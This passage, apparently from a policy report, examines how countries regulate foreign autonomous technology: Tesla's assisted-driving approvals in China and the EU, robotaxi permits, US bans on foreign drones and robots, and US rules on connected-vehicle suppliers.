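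Tesla had now met the data rules, but it still could not offer its full software. In January 2025 Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla's training video out of the country, and that the US government would not let Tesla train its software inside China. Tesla had been training the system on videos of Chinese streets found online. It launched city driving features in China in February 2025, but soon suspended the rollout to wait for regulatory approval. Regulators also had Tesla change the product's name, and it now sells the system as Tesla Assisted Driving.

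The wait partly ended on 4 December 2026, when Tesla announced the upgrade for some models. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) reports that the system handles intersections and responds to pedestrians and cyclists, while earlier versions worked only on motorways. The driver must supervise throughout. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) adds that cars with the older HW3 computer cannot get the feature through a software update, and that the rollout does not show that China has granted the broader approval Musk hopes for this month. A company representative has spoken of "partial approval", the term Musk used in November 2025.

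More than two and a half years passed between the compliance list and this rollout. It is unclear how much of that time went to safety review and how much to data questions or bargaining with Washington. Chinese makers had a shorter wait, and BYD and the brands that work with Huawei extended city driving functions across their ranges. Tesla's sales in China fell 15 percent in the first ten months of 2026, while the electric-car market fell 4.7 percent. The delay may explain only a small part of that drop, since Tesla's package costs 64,000 yuan, which is expensive for China. The heads of two rivals, Xpeng and the driving-software maker Momenta, said they would welcome Tesla's system.

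### What officials could check, and who gained

Officials can most easily check conditions on what a product shows. Anyone can open Google Maps and look for Korean coordinates, and a laboratory can test whether a car blurs the faces it films. Conditions on storage are harder to check, because an inspector can confirm that a server in Shanghai holds the data but not that no copy exists elsewhere. The Norwegian tests of Chinese vehicles also showed that outsiders can learn little from encrypted traffic. India's interface rule is stronger on paper because the most detailed data never reach the foreign company's servers, but somebody still has to verify that the interface works as described.

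Conditions also differ in whether a host can enforce them after the data have left the country. South Korea can revoke Google's permit and stop further deliveries, but it cannot recall a file already on servers abroad. The "red button" may help control what Google displays, but it does not affect copies. The rule that contour lines never leave Korea therefore protects more than the emergency powers do, and an official with limited time would do best to negotiate which data can be exported before approval.

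Local firms gained most where the host required a licensed partner. TMAP, the two Indian photography companies and Baidu each got work that the foreign company might otherwise have done itself. In Korea, using a partner also means the government does not have to tell Google where the country's military bases are. The case for requiring a partner is weaker in China, where a foreign carmaker may have to hand its road data to a competitor. Germany's opt-out and the removal of Korean coordinates brought local companies no such work, but both achieved what the host wanted.

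Data conditions can also make a system's driving worse. Software that has seen few Chinese junctions is more likely to misread one, so a rule that keeps road video inside the country may protect a military site but make the crossing outside it more dangerous. Tesla's place on the 2024 list showed that its cars handled data as China required, but it was not evidence that they could drive safely through a Chinese city.

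## Approving behaviour: automated driving from abroad

An official has to test a foreign car's driving to find out whether it will stop for a pedestrian. This is the simplest form of entry control based on behaviour. European governments have certified cars before sale for decades, so they already had a procedure when cars began to steer themselves.

### Levels of automation and type approval

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). Foreign systems now seeking entry mostly fall between these extremes:

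- Level 2: the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions, and a person must take over when prompted.
- Level 4: the car drives itself within a set area or set conditions and can stop safely without human help. Driverless taxis belong here.

A car's automation level depends on who has to supervise, and is a poor guide to how much the car can do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, handles city junctions but counts as Level 2 because the driver must keep watching.

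Type approval is official certification that a vehicle model or function meets the rules, given before anyone sells it or switches it on. In the United States, makers certify their own cars and the regulator investigates afterwards. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components. An ordinary EU approval from one national authority holds in all 27 member states, and the maker chooses where to apply. Most host countries in the EU therefore rely on another country's engineers instead of testing the foreign cars themselves.

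### The Dutch examination of Tesla

Tesla applied in the Netherlands for approval of FSD Supervised. The system did not fully meet UN Regulation 171, which sets the common rules for Level 2 systems, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, argued in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go beyond what even the planned amendments to that regulation would allow.

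RDW therefore used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, an exception for technology that the harmonised rules do not yet cover. Under it, a national authority can provisionally approve a system for its own territory if the system is as safe as the rules would require. The authority then asks the European Commission to authorise the system for the whole EU. In the meantime, other member states can choose whether to recognise the provisional approval. Ford had already used this route for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system.

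RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs by RDW staff, lasting more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe, and compared test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system.

The more widely quoted figures come from Tesla itself: 1.6 million kilometres on European roads, more than 4,500 track scenarios and documents covering over 400 requirements. Tesla also counted 13,000 ride-alongs, which The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) lists as evaluations. But heise's *Tesla names new date for FSD approval in Europe* reports that these were demonstration drives for customers with a Tesla employee at the wheel, so they are better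 seen as marketing than as testing.

On 10 April 2026 RDW approved one version of Tesla's software, 2026.3.6, for at least 36 months. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but cameras track their eyes, and the car warns them if they look away. If they ignore the warnings, the system switches off and the car is designed to come to a controlled stop. Drivers must finish a tutorial and a quiz before first using the system. Tesla must report to RDW every month instead of the usual once a year.

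After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the approved system without a relevant incident. This is reassuring about gross faults, but Dutch roads see roughly one death per 200 million kilometres, so ordinary drivers would probably also cover 24 million without a fatal crash. The average is about 600 kilometres per car, which is too few to show whether drivers grow careless after months of use. RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems in April, but only "at least as safe" in June.

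RDW has not published its test data, because Tesla considers them commercially sensitive. RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Foreign regulators can see the application file in committee, but outside researchers cannot check the result. This is a serious weakness because one authority's judgement may bind 26 other countries.

### Speeding, ice and a name

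Speeding was the most contentious issue. The version RDW approved let the driver set a "Speed Offset" of up to 50 percent above the detected limit. *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe*, published by evmagazine.eu, reports that Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, was "quite surprised" to learn that FSD permits speeding. On 30 April another Swedish body, the Transport Administration, wrote to the EU committee recommending a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the function. It argued that machines that systematically break speed limits undermine both the law and the safety benefits that justify automation.

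Danish and Estonian officials replied that the driver is responsible for the car's speed, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* reports. That determines who pays the fine, but a type approval is supposed to judge what the machine does, and a crash is just as severe whoever is responsible. A car travelling at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone has more than twice the kinetic energy of one at the limit.

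Tesla partly gave way in the autumn. It cut the margin to 10 percent, and the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier. A car doing 55 km/h in a 50 zone has about a fifth more kinetic energy than one at the limit, so most of the danger has gone, but the Swedish objection of principle still stands. ETSC also considers any offset unlawful, as it argued before the reduction in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

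Jukka Juhola, a Finnish official, wanted to know whether the system was safe at 80 km/h on icy roads and how it would respond to a moose. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, at the start of winter, after Tesla had changed the system's name and tightened its speed settings, neither of which has anything to do with ice. RDW tested the system in extreme weather, and the results may have satisfied the Finns, but nobody outside the process can tell.

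Officials in several countries thought that the name "Full Self-Driving" misled buyers. This matters for safety because a Level 2 system depends on a driver who knows to supervise it. Elon Musk had urged customers to press their governments, and owners had sent regulators large numbers of emails. Stein-Helge Mundal of the Norwegian roads administration then complained about the effort of answering "misled consumers". In September 2026 Tesla proposed a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, to Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger.

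Regulators also had reason to distrust Tesla's evidence. The company had given Swedish and Dutch officials safety figures that researchers consider misleading, according to a Reuters review described in Stan (2026), *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*. RDW answered that it had checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data and had not relied on that data alone. This is a good defence of the Dutch approval, but a country that recognises the approval has no comparable tests of its own.

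It is also unclear who would investigate a serious crash. On 24 June the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry after a Tesla, reportedly in self-driving mode, hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. Europe has no equivalent body, as ETSC (2026) pointed out in letters to transport ministers. When a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would monitor the system in countries that adopt its approval, RDW replied only that it would contact the national authorities if a situation arose. A host that adopts another country's approval should settle beforehand who will monitor the system and investigate crashes, since a software fault affects every car that runs the same version.

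### Twelve countries and one postponed vote

Member states decide on EU-wide approval in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must vote in favour. If the committee rejects the proposal, the Dutch approval and the national recognitions of it lapse after six months.

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Approved the system on 10 April 2026. Requests EU-wide approval, and sent a revised list of changes on 10 November |
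| Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium, Denmark | Recognised the Dutch approval in May and June. Estonia had not decided in June how to vote |
| Finland | Recognised it in November without committing itself to a yes in the EU vote |
| Italy | Recognised it in November, the twelfth country where the system is legal |
| Germany | Has not recognised it, but supports EU approval with the new name and the 10 percent margin |
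| Sweden | Its agencies objected to speeding, which was still a concern in October. The government wants EU-wide approval after a safety evaluation |
| France | Will not authorise the system before an EU vote. Speeding was still a concern in October |
| Spain | Ran 30 test cars from November 2025, with no reported incident in 80,000 km by May |
| Czechia | Stated in May that recognition is not automatic, and that it must check the system against its own traffic law |
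| Norway | Raised concerns about speed and the name. It is outside the EU and has no vote |

Sweden's position is the least settled. Carlson (2026), the responsible minister, told parliament in *Svar på fråga 2025/26:889 av Rickard Nordin (C)* that the government aimed for EU-wide approval of systems such as Tesla's. Seven weeks earlier, the Transport Administration had recommended against it.

Approval needs fifteen countries' votes, and those countries must hold 65 percent of the EU's population, which is the harder condition to meet. The twelve countries that have granted recognition hold about 28.7 percent (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). Adding Germany would bring that to about 47 percent, and adding both Germany and France would still leave it slightly short of 65. As the Finnish decision shows, recognition also does not commit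 a country to vote in favour. A few large countries can therefore hold out for changes that a dozen smaller ones did not demand.

The committee discussed the file at earlier meetings without voting, and the Commission has moved the next meeting from 1 December to 7 and then 15 December. The draft agenda lists the Dutch request "with possible vote". In a letter reported at the start of December, the Commission wrote that all parties still thought technical changes were needed to remove safety concerns. Musk nevertheless expects approval in December, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026).

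### A European version and an American one

RDW stated in April that Teslas in Europe and the United States run different software, and that the two versions of FSD are "NOT comparable". This is some evidence against the hope that importing countries can improve a product in its home market. American drivers can choose modes such as "Hurry" and "Mad Max", which Tesla does not offer in Europe. Tesla also still sells the system in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", as Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

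The European conditions changed the product, but only where the regulators had power over it. Tesla can easily maintain this split because it can send each region its own software without building a different car. RDW did not explain how much the two versions differ, and they may well share most of their underlying model. If so, some of Tesla's work for Europe could reach American drivers, though none of the known concessions has reached them.

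The effect spread more widely within Europe. Germany had not admitted the system when it negotiated the name and the 10 percent margin, yet Tesla applied both across its European market. Germany could offer more support than any small country in a vote that Tesla needs to win. Bilger also said that Germany would consider acting alone if the EU vote failed, which gave Tesla a second reason to satisfy him.

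RDW's statement also limits what evidence from abroad can prove. US authorities are investigating FSD for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras have poor visibility. If the versions are not comparable, those cases are weaker evidence about European cars, and Tesla cannot use billions of American kilometres to show that the European version is safe. Tesla's German sales page still advertises the system as seven times safer than human drivers, based on an estimated American average.

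### Taxis without drivers

A Level 4 taxi has no driver to hold responsible, so the host country has to decide who is responsible for the car as well as how it should drive. Several countries have moved responsibility from drivers to systems and companies, and have added operating permits for transport services on top of type approval. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish Transport Agency, thinks such permits could suit Sweden too.

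The main foreign operators are Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai from China, and Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The authorities that regulate them vary more from country to country than the tests do.

| Host | Foreign services | Who decides | What the authority examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Baidu announced plans with the American ride company Lyft in 2025 | The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the operating area | Whether the car can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop unaided, and how well it resists hackers |
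| Switzerland | Baidu with the state-owned bus company PostBus, and WeRide near Zurich | The federal roads office, with the cantons deciding on routes | The vehicle, the route and the arrangements for supervising cars remotely |
| Britain | Waymo announced a London service in 2025, and Baidu planned trials there with Uber | The transport secretary. Transport for London must also consent to taxi-like services in the capital | Whether the car drives at least as safely as a careful and competent human |
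| United Arab Emirates | WeRide in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese companies in Dubai | Mainly the transport authority of each emirate | Performance in stages, from trials with staff on board to paid rides in empty cars |
| Japan | Waymo began driving in Tokyo in 2025, with people at the wheel | The transport ministry approves the vehicle, and the prefecture's public safety commission permits the service | The conditions in which the car may drive itself, and the operator's plan for monitoring it |

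Abu Dhabi moved fastest, and WeRide began paid driverless rides there in late 2025. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but does not expect the full system to be working before the second half of 2027, so it created a separate permit for earlier pilots. In Japan, foreign software can also run in a domestic carmaker's vehicles. The British company Wayve started a taxi pilot in Tokyo with Nissan and Uber in March 2026.

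These procedures were written to judge driving, and the maker's nationality is not a licensing criterion. They treat security mainly as protection against outside hackers and make the company responsible for it. They do not cover orders from the company's own government, the danger that worried Oslo about its buses. A host that fears such an order needs another legal power, like the one the United States uses to bar Chinese driving software. European officials' reported objections to Tesla's system were about speed, ice and its name, not about who in the United States could send the cars a command.

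Safety law can require a remote link that security officials would like to close. German law requires a human technical supervisor who can remotely deactivate a driverless vehicle or approve a manoeuvre for it. Somebody has to deal with a taxi that has stopped in a junction, but whoever controls the link could stop the whole fleet. A host could require the supervisors to work on its own territory for a company under its own law, much as South Korea did with Google's map data. It can also limit the number of cars. The EU's first rules for driverless vehicles, adopted in 2022, capped approvals at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, which limits the damage from a faulty or hostile update.

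## Refusing by place of manufacture: drones

A driving test does little to reassure a host country that fears what the maker's home government might order. The United States has responded to that fear by refusing drones based on where they are made. It first restricted which drones its own soldiers could fly, and by December 2025 it had barred nearly every new foreign model.

### From an army order to a deadline in law

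In August 2017 the US Army told its units to stop using drones from China's DJI, citing cyber vulnerabilities. The defence act for 2020 barred the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese-made drones, and early that year the Interior Department grounded its fleet of about 800. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended the ban to the rest of the federal government and, from December 2025, to purchases with federal grants. Farmers, and police departments spending their own budgets, could still buy DJI drones unless their state prohibited it.

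The Pentagon also lists DJI as a company that supports China's military. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that an appeals court told a lower court in August to reconsider that listing. The judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to the Chinese defence industry. The lower court had wrongly relied on the unclassified record alone.

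Section 1709 of the defence act for 2025 also affected private buyers. It gave the national security agencies until 23 December 2025 to decide whether equipment from DJI and Autel, a smaller Chinese maker, posed an unacceptable risk. If an agency found such a risk, or if no agency decided in time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecoms, had to add the equipment to its Covered List of products that may not enter the market.

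Under Section 1709, DJI would be refused if no agency acted. Agencies had little reason to begin a review, because one that cleared DJI would have had to answer for any later incident, while one that did nothing risked very little. The law of the sea has the opposite default, so a research voyage may go ahead if the coastal state does not respond.

There is no public evidence that any agency examined a DJI or Autel drone for this purpose. According to DJI's *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the company wrote to five senior officials in March 2025 to offer its products for inspection and never got a reply. On 21 December, two days before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House declared that all foreign-made drones, along with the equipment named in Section 1709, posed an unacceptable risk. The published text relies on executive orders, government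 guidance and news reports and describes no test of a drone, though the agencies may have had classified evidence. Section 1709 calls for a decision by "an appropriate national security agency", and the FCC reasoned that the group's finding was enough because several such agencies had agreed to it.

### Radio approval as a gate

Almost every electronic product emits some radio energy, so its maker needs FCC authorisation before selling it in the United States. A laboratory measures the emissions, and a private certification body working under FCC rules then approves the model. The procedure was designed to prevent interference and does not check where a drone sends its video. Since 2022 the FCC has also used it for security. Applicants must certify that their product is not on the Covered List, and certification bodies must reject any product that is.

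This makes refusal easy. Makers already have to apply for approval, so the government needs no new inspectors, and one entry on a list stops a whole class of products. But the approval requirement only controls sales. Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC’s Covered List* (2026) explains that owners may keep flying drones they already have, and that shops may keep importing and selling models approved before the listing.

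On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones to the list, along with their critical parts, including cameras, flight controllers, batteries, motors and associated software. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells called this much broader than the industry had expected. Until then, the list had named particular companies, such as Huawei.

The exemption for approved models protects makers only partly. The FCC set aside authorisations that DJI had received in the 30 days before the listing. DJI says this affected 14 products, five of them drones, and estimates the loss at $700 million. It expects to lose another $860 million in 2026 because it cannot launch 25 new models. These estimates come from a litigant, but they suggest that a ban on new models alone is costly for a company that replaces its range quickly. Holland & Knight (2025) point out that makers often need fresh approval after minor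 changes to a product. A maker may therefore struggle to replace a discontinued or faulty chip in an old model.

### What changed in 2026

The government soon made exceptions. Four groups of foreign drones and parts can now get through:

- those on the Blue UAS list, the Pentagon's register of vetted drones, until January 2028;
- those that qualify as American under federal purchasing rules, with final manufacture in the United States and more than 65 percent of component costs spent there, also until January 2028;
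- those with a "conditional approval" from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security; and
- toy drones, since June.

DJI and Autel cannot use any of these routes, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). The law firm Wiley noted in *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025) that they would stay barred even if they built their drones in America. The listing therefore gives them no reason to make safer drones.

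DJI asked the FCC in January to reconsider, and in February it petitioned a federal appeals court. The FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* argued that the petition was premature because a bureau, rather than the full commission, had issued the listing. DJI replied that the FCC has no deadline for acting on a request for reconsideration, so the ban could escape judicial review indefinitely. DJI had to supply the technical evidence itself, and did so in June, about six months after the ban, by filing an outside security assessment of two of its drone systems. The FCC's *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology* (2026) invited responses until late August.

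The FCC also found that a ban on named makers is easy to evade. In a notice of 17 July (Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology, 2026), it proposed to stop sales of approved models from nine companies. It suspects eight of them of selling DJI equipment under other names. The evidence includes teardowns by hobbyists, Reddit posts and, for three companies, application files that still showed a listed firm's branding. None of the eight answered the FCC's questions properly. Certification bodies had approved all these products, which weakens the usual claim that origin is easy to check.

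The ninth company, the Chinese farm-drone maker XAG, asked for more time on two questions because Chinese export-control law might forbid it to answer them. This request is the strongest support for the government's case in the published files. It shows that a supplier country's law can interfere with a host's investigation, which inspecting the drone would not reveal, but it does not show that XAG's drones spy on anybody.

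Four days later the FCC (2026) proposed to end private sales of approved foreign drones that it considers "military-grade", including those that can fly in swarms. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) reports that the category would include drones with lidar (laser scanning), thermal cameras or spraying equipment. Fire crews use thermal cameras to find missing people, and farmers use spraying equipment on crops. The figure in TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* is weak evidence of public opinion, because the people who answer such notices are mostly those with something to lose. The article also reports that even Skydio, the main American rival, did not fully endorse the plan, which is harder to dismiss.

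### Do the reasons fit the scope?

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) gives the agencies' full reasoning. They feared that foreign drones could film sensitive places, send the data abroad, or stop working after a hostile update. They also feared attacks on crowds at the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics, and wanted American factories that could supply the country in a war.

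The fears about data and updates apply to some countries far more than others. The agencies wrote that "certain legal regimes in foreign countries" can force makers to hand over data or change a drone's behaviour. That describes China well but does not obviously describe France or Japan, whose drones the listing also covers. The listing also covers American companies with factories abroad, as Pillsbury notes, although their headquarters are subject to American courts.

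The crowd-safety argument is even weaker. An attacker at the World Cup could have used any drone already on sale or already owned, and an American drone can carry a bomb as well as a Chinese one. Restrictions on flying near stadiums and equipment to detect or disable intruding drones address that danger directly, while keeping future models off the market does little to reduce it.

The exemptions also fit the security reasons poorly. The 65 percent rule is based on cost, so a cheap foreign radio module that could carry data out uses up less of the allowance than an expensive foreign motor that could not. Conditional approval does involve a risk evaluation. But Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that applicants must also commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, so a drone from an allied factory apparently cannot qualify on safety alone.

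The government answers that dependence on foreign factories is itself the danger. It says American makers must meet "both peacetime and wartime demand" without foreign parts. Skydio's experience gives this some support. In October 2024 China sanctioned the company over sales to Taiwan, which cut off its battery supplier, and Skydio had to ration customers to one battery per drone. A ban limited to surveillance risks would have done nothing about batteries. Concern about dependence also explains why the list includes motors and American companies' foreign factories. But it justifies cutting dependence on China much better than refusing allied suppliers, who could provide the batteries that China withholds.

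The government can say it is dealing with older drones in steps. An FCC order of October 2025 lets officials stop sales of approved models after weighing the economic effects, and the two July proposals use that power. Neither would ground drones that people already own. This restraint is sensible, because grounding them all would leave many police and fire services without drones at once, but it also leaves most of the stated surveillance risk in place for years. Techdirt's *The Trump FCC's Chinese Drone Ban* (2026) calls the policy protectionist. The policy's scope is easier to explain as industrial policy than as a defence against spying, though the government admits this in its published reasons.

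### What refusal has cost, and who has grown

Before the listing, estimates commonly put DJI's share of the American market at 70 to 90 percent. Chinese makers have more than 90 percent of the market for agricultural spray drones, according to Kiowa County Press. Americans who need a new model therefore often have no cheap substitute. Skydio stopped selling to consumers in 2023 to focus on companies, police and the military. In a leaked 2021 memo, Interior Department staff reportedly complained that the drones the Pentagon had approved cost eight to fourteen times as much as the ones they had used before.

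Florida's ban grounded drones that public agencies already owned. A 2021 state law required a list of approved makers, and in 2023 agencies had to stop flying drones from any other maker. The first list had five companies, including Parrot of France, so Florida, unlike the FCC, began by accepting an ally's products. Sergeant David Cruz of the Orlando police told a state Senate committee that approved drones had failed five times in eighteen months, while the department's DJI drones had not failed in five years. The legislature then set aside $25 million to help agencies replace their fleets.

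Cruz's comparison is rough because it lacks flight hours for both fleets, and it came from a user who wanted the old drones back. American drones have also improved since 2023. But someone could die if a drone fails during a search, and Florida imposed its ban without first checking whether the replacements worked as well. A host planning such a ban could run both fleets side by side for a few months and publish the failure rates.

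The FCC says that American drone makers have raised billions of dollars and created thousands of jobs since the December listing. Its examples include $600 million for the delivery company Zipline in January 2026 and Skydio's promise in April to spend $3.5 billion on American manufacturing. Other examples had little to do with the ban. Louisiana announced one factory in October 2025, before the listing, and Anduril's new plant makes combat drones, which do not compete with DJI's camera drones. Zipline's funding came a month after the listing, so investors had probably been discussing it beforehand. Military orders were also growing. The ban has very likely helped, especially makers of police and farm drones, but the FCC has not estimated how much, and the money raised does not yet mean cheaper or more reliable drones.

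### India's ban and Japan's purchasing rule

India banned imports of finished drones and drone kits in February 2022, with exceptions for research, defence and security. Parts could still come in freely. The government paired the ban with a subsidy of 1.2 billion rupees, about $16 million, spread over three years and tied to the value that makers added in India.

The combination produced many Indian drone companies, but much of the technology in their products was still Chinese. In February 2025 the Indian army cancelled contracts for 400 drones because they contained Chinese parts. Later that year officials were preparing a larger programme, worth about 20 billion rupees, that would also support component makers. India had regulated where drones were assembled, but a buyer can infer little from that about who wrote the software or made the radio. The American rule covers parts from the start,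 which closes that gap. It also hurts American manufacturers that depend on foreign motors and batteries, so the rule has exemptions.

Japan chose a narrower measure. Since April 2021 its ministries have had to consult the government's cybersecurity officials before buying drones for sensitive work, such as defence, criminal investigation or critical infrastructure inspection. The policy does not name China, and private buyers, such as farmers, can still choose DJI drones. The government also funded the development of a secure domestic drone, which ACSL began selling as the Soten.

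Japan's approach seems the best of the three against espionage, because it concentrates effort where a leak would matter. It protects much less against a supplier that could disable thousands of private drones at once, and Japan still depends on Chinese factories. A country that expects a war over its supply lines might reasonably want more protection, though buying from allies would cost it far less than refusing all foreign suppliers.

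### From drones to routers and robots

The FCC has since applied the drone formula to other products. Its current list covers products based on where they are made, regardless of the maker's nationality (FCC, 2026).

| Added | Foreign-made products | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drones and their critical parts | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
| March 2026 | Consumer routers | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
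| July 2026 | Power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
| July 2026 | Advanced robotic devices | Pentagon only |

The last entry covers the widest range of autonomous systems. Fenwick describes the category as machines that can move around and avoid obstacles, including humanoids and four-legged robots. It also covers household robots that vacuum floors, mow lawns and clean pools, according to *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here's why* (2026). As with drones, models approved before the listing (28 July for these robots) can stay on sale. Cooley (2026) explains that robots made in the United States are exempt from the ban if domestic parts exceed 65 percent of component costs, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029.

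The agencies warned that hostile actors could use robots to watch Americans or could take control of the robots remotely. The flaws that researchers found in Unitree's robots make the second warning credible. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) describes the measure as aimed mainly at China, but the measure also covers a South Korean robot vacuum. The stated reasons concern spying, sabotage and supply, and do not include errors by the robot itself, such as misjudging the distance to a child.

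Freezing approved designs may even make such faults harder to correct. In October the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to a robot approved before the listing, while permanent rules for older products were still pending. Repairs that affect safety should have a standing exemption, because the faulty machine stays in use while each waiver is decided.

Since 13 October the FCC has also refused devices with certain chips from companies on the Covered List, wherever the device is made, and it has already blocked two products with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Wiley's lawyers point out that there is no central list of the suppliers whose chips are forbidden. Law360's *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes* reports that business groups that normally welcome this FCC's deregulation have objected to its import limits. A rule about chips targets the hazard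 more closely than a rule about where a device is assembled, because a chip with a hidden function can be put in a device made in any country. But it also requires every manufacturer to know where its suppliers get their chips.

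## Refusing by ownership and supplier: connected vehicles

The American drone listing depends on where a factory is, but for cars the United States looks at who controls the companies that supply the software and radio parts. A Lincoln SUV assembled in China can therefore stay on sale in the United States, while Polestar, a Swedish brand under Chinese control, cannot sell new models there even if they are built in South Carolina.

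### Two parts of a car

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has kept it. It applies to "connected vehicles", meaning road vehicles that communicate by radio with any outside network or device, which describes almost every new car. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), regulates two parts of such a car:

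- The connectivity system, which sends, receives or processes radio signals above 450 megahertz. It includes cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite links, and the rule covers both its hardware and its software.
- The automated driving system, which can do all the driving for sustained periods. Here the rule covers only the software.

The rule's definition of automated driving matches Levels 3 to 5 on the SAE scale, so it excludes Level 2 driver assistance. An American carmaker could still buy a Level 2 system, even one that handles city junctions, from a Chinese developer, provided the car's link to the outside world came from another supplier. The rule also excludes vehicles heavier than 4,536 kilograms, so it would not cover a city bus like the one Ruter tested in Oslo.

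The rule bans a part if the company that designed, developed, made or supplied it is headquartered or incorporated in China or Russia, acts on either government's orders, or is controlled by people or companies that fit that description. Board seats, a special share, an informal agreement or a "dominant minority" of the votes can be enough for control, even if no one has used that power. Employing Chinese citizens does not by itself bring a supplier under the ban.

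Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control face a broader ban. They may not sell any connected car in the United States, even if every chip and line of code comes from an American company. They also may not offer commercial services there with self-driving cars, which shuts out the Chinese taxi operators now working in Abu Dhabi.

The bans on software and on Chinese-controlled carmakers start with model year 2027. The ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. Owners may keep older cars, and importers may still bring in hardware to repair cars from before model year 2030.

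### Yearly declarations

Companies certify their own compliance, and nobody tests the cars. At least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year, the carmaker files a declaration certifying that no covered software comes from a company with a forbidden link. Hardware importers file a similar one. If nothing has changed since the previous year, a short confirmation is enough. Companies must investigate their suppliers before filing and keep the records for ten years, and a knowingly false declaration can bring penalties. The bureau may check declarations but does not have to.

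The September 2024 draft would also have required companies to submit lists of components and of the outside addresses to which the hardware connects, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's final rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The final version lets companies keep the component records themselves. Dropping the address list seems a real loss, because officials could have learned from it where each model sends its data, something the Norwegian testers needed years of recordings to learn about a single car. A software update requires a new declaration only if it makes the old one wrong about the supplier. That is consistent for a rule about suppliers, but it means officials learn little about what the software does.

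### General and specific authorisations

The bureau can authorise transactions that the rule otherwise forbids in two ways. One is a general authorisation, which the bureau publishes and any company that meets the stated conditions can use without applying. The draft rule proposed general authorisations for makers of fewer than 1,000 vehicles, for cars that spend fewer than 30 days a year on public roads, and for display, testing and research. Companies under Chinese or Russian control cannot use general authorisations.

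A company applying for a specific authorisation must describe the parts and their suppliers, identify the ultimate owners, and explain how it would limit the Chinese or Russian government's access or influence. Officials mainly weigh the risks that data could leak from the car and that someone could manipulate it remotely. They can require audits or outside assessments as a condition. They have 90 days to decide but can extend the deadline, and they can change or withdraw an authorisation at any time.

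The bureau does not publish its decisions. A refused applicant has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau. Under the rule, the appeal decision must give reasons and answer the applicant's arguments, but the first decision need not, which became important for Polestar.

### The risk argument

Like the agencies behind the drone listing, the bureau argues first that foreign governments, here China's and Russia's, can make companies hand over data or interfere with their products. It adds that China has already placed malware in the networks of American infrastructure, and that China's army has modernisation goals for 2027.

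The malware is good evidence that China prepares for sabotage, but weaker evidence that it would use Chinese cars for this, because the best-known of these intrusions exploited ordinary security flaws in equipment sold by American companies. A state that can break into American products has less need of access through Chinese ones. However, a supplier's access is easier to keep and harder to notice, since the supplier has a legitimate reason to connect to the car every week.

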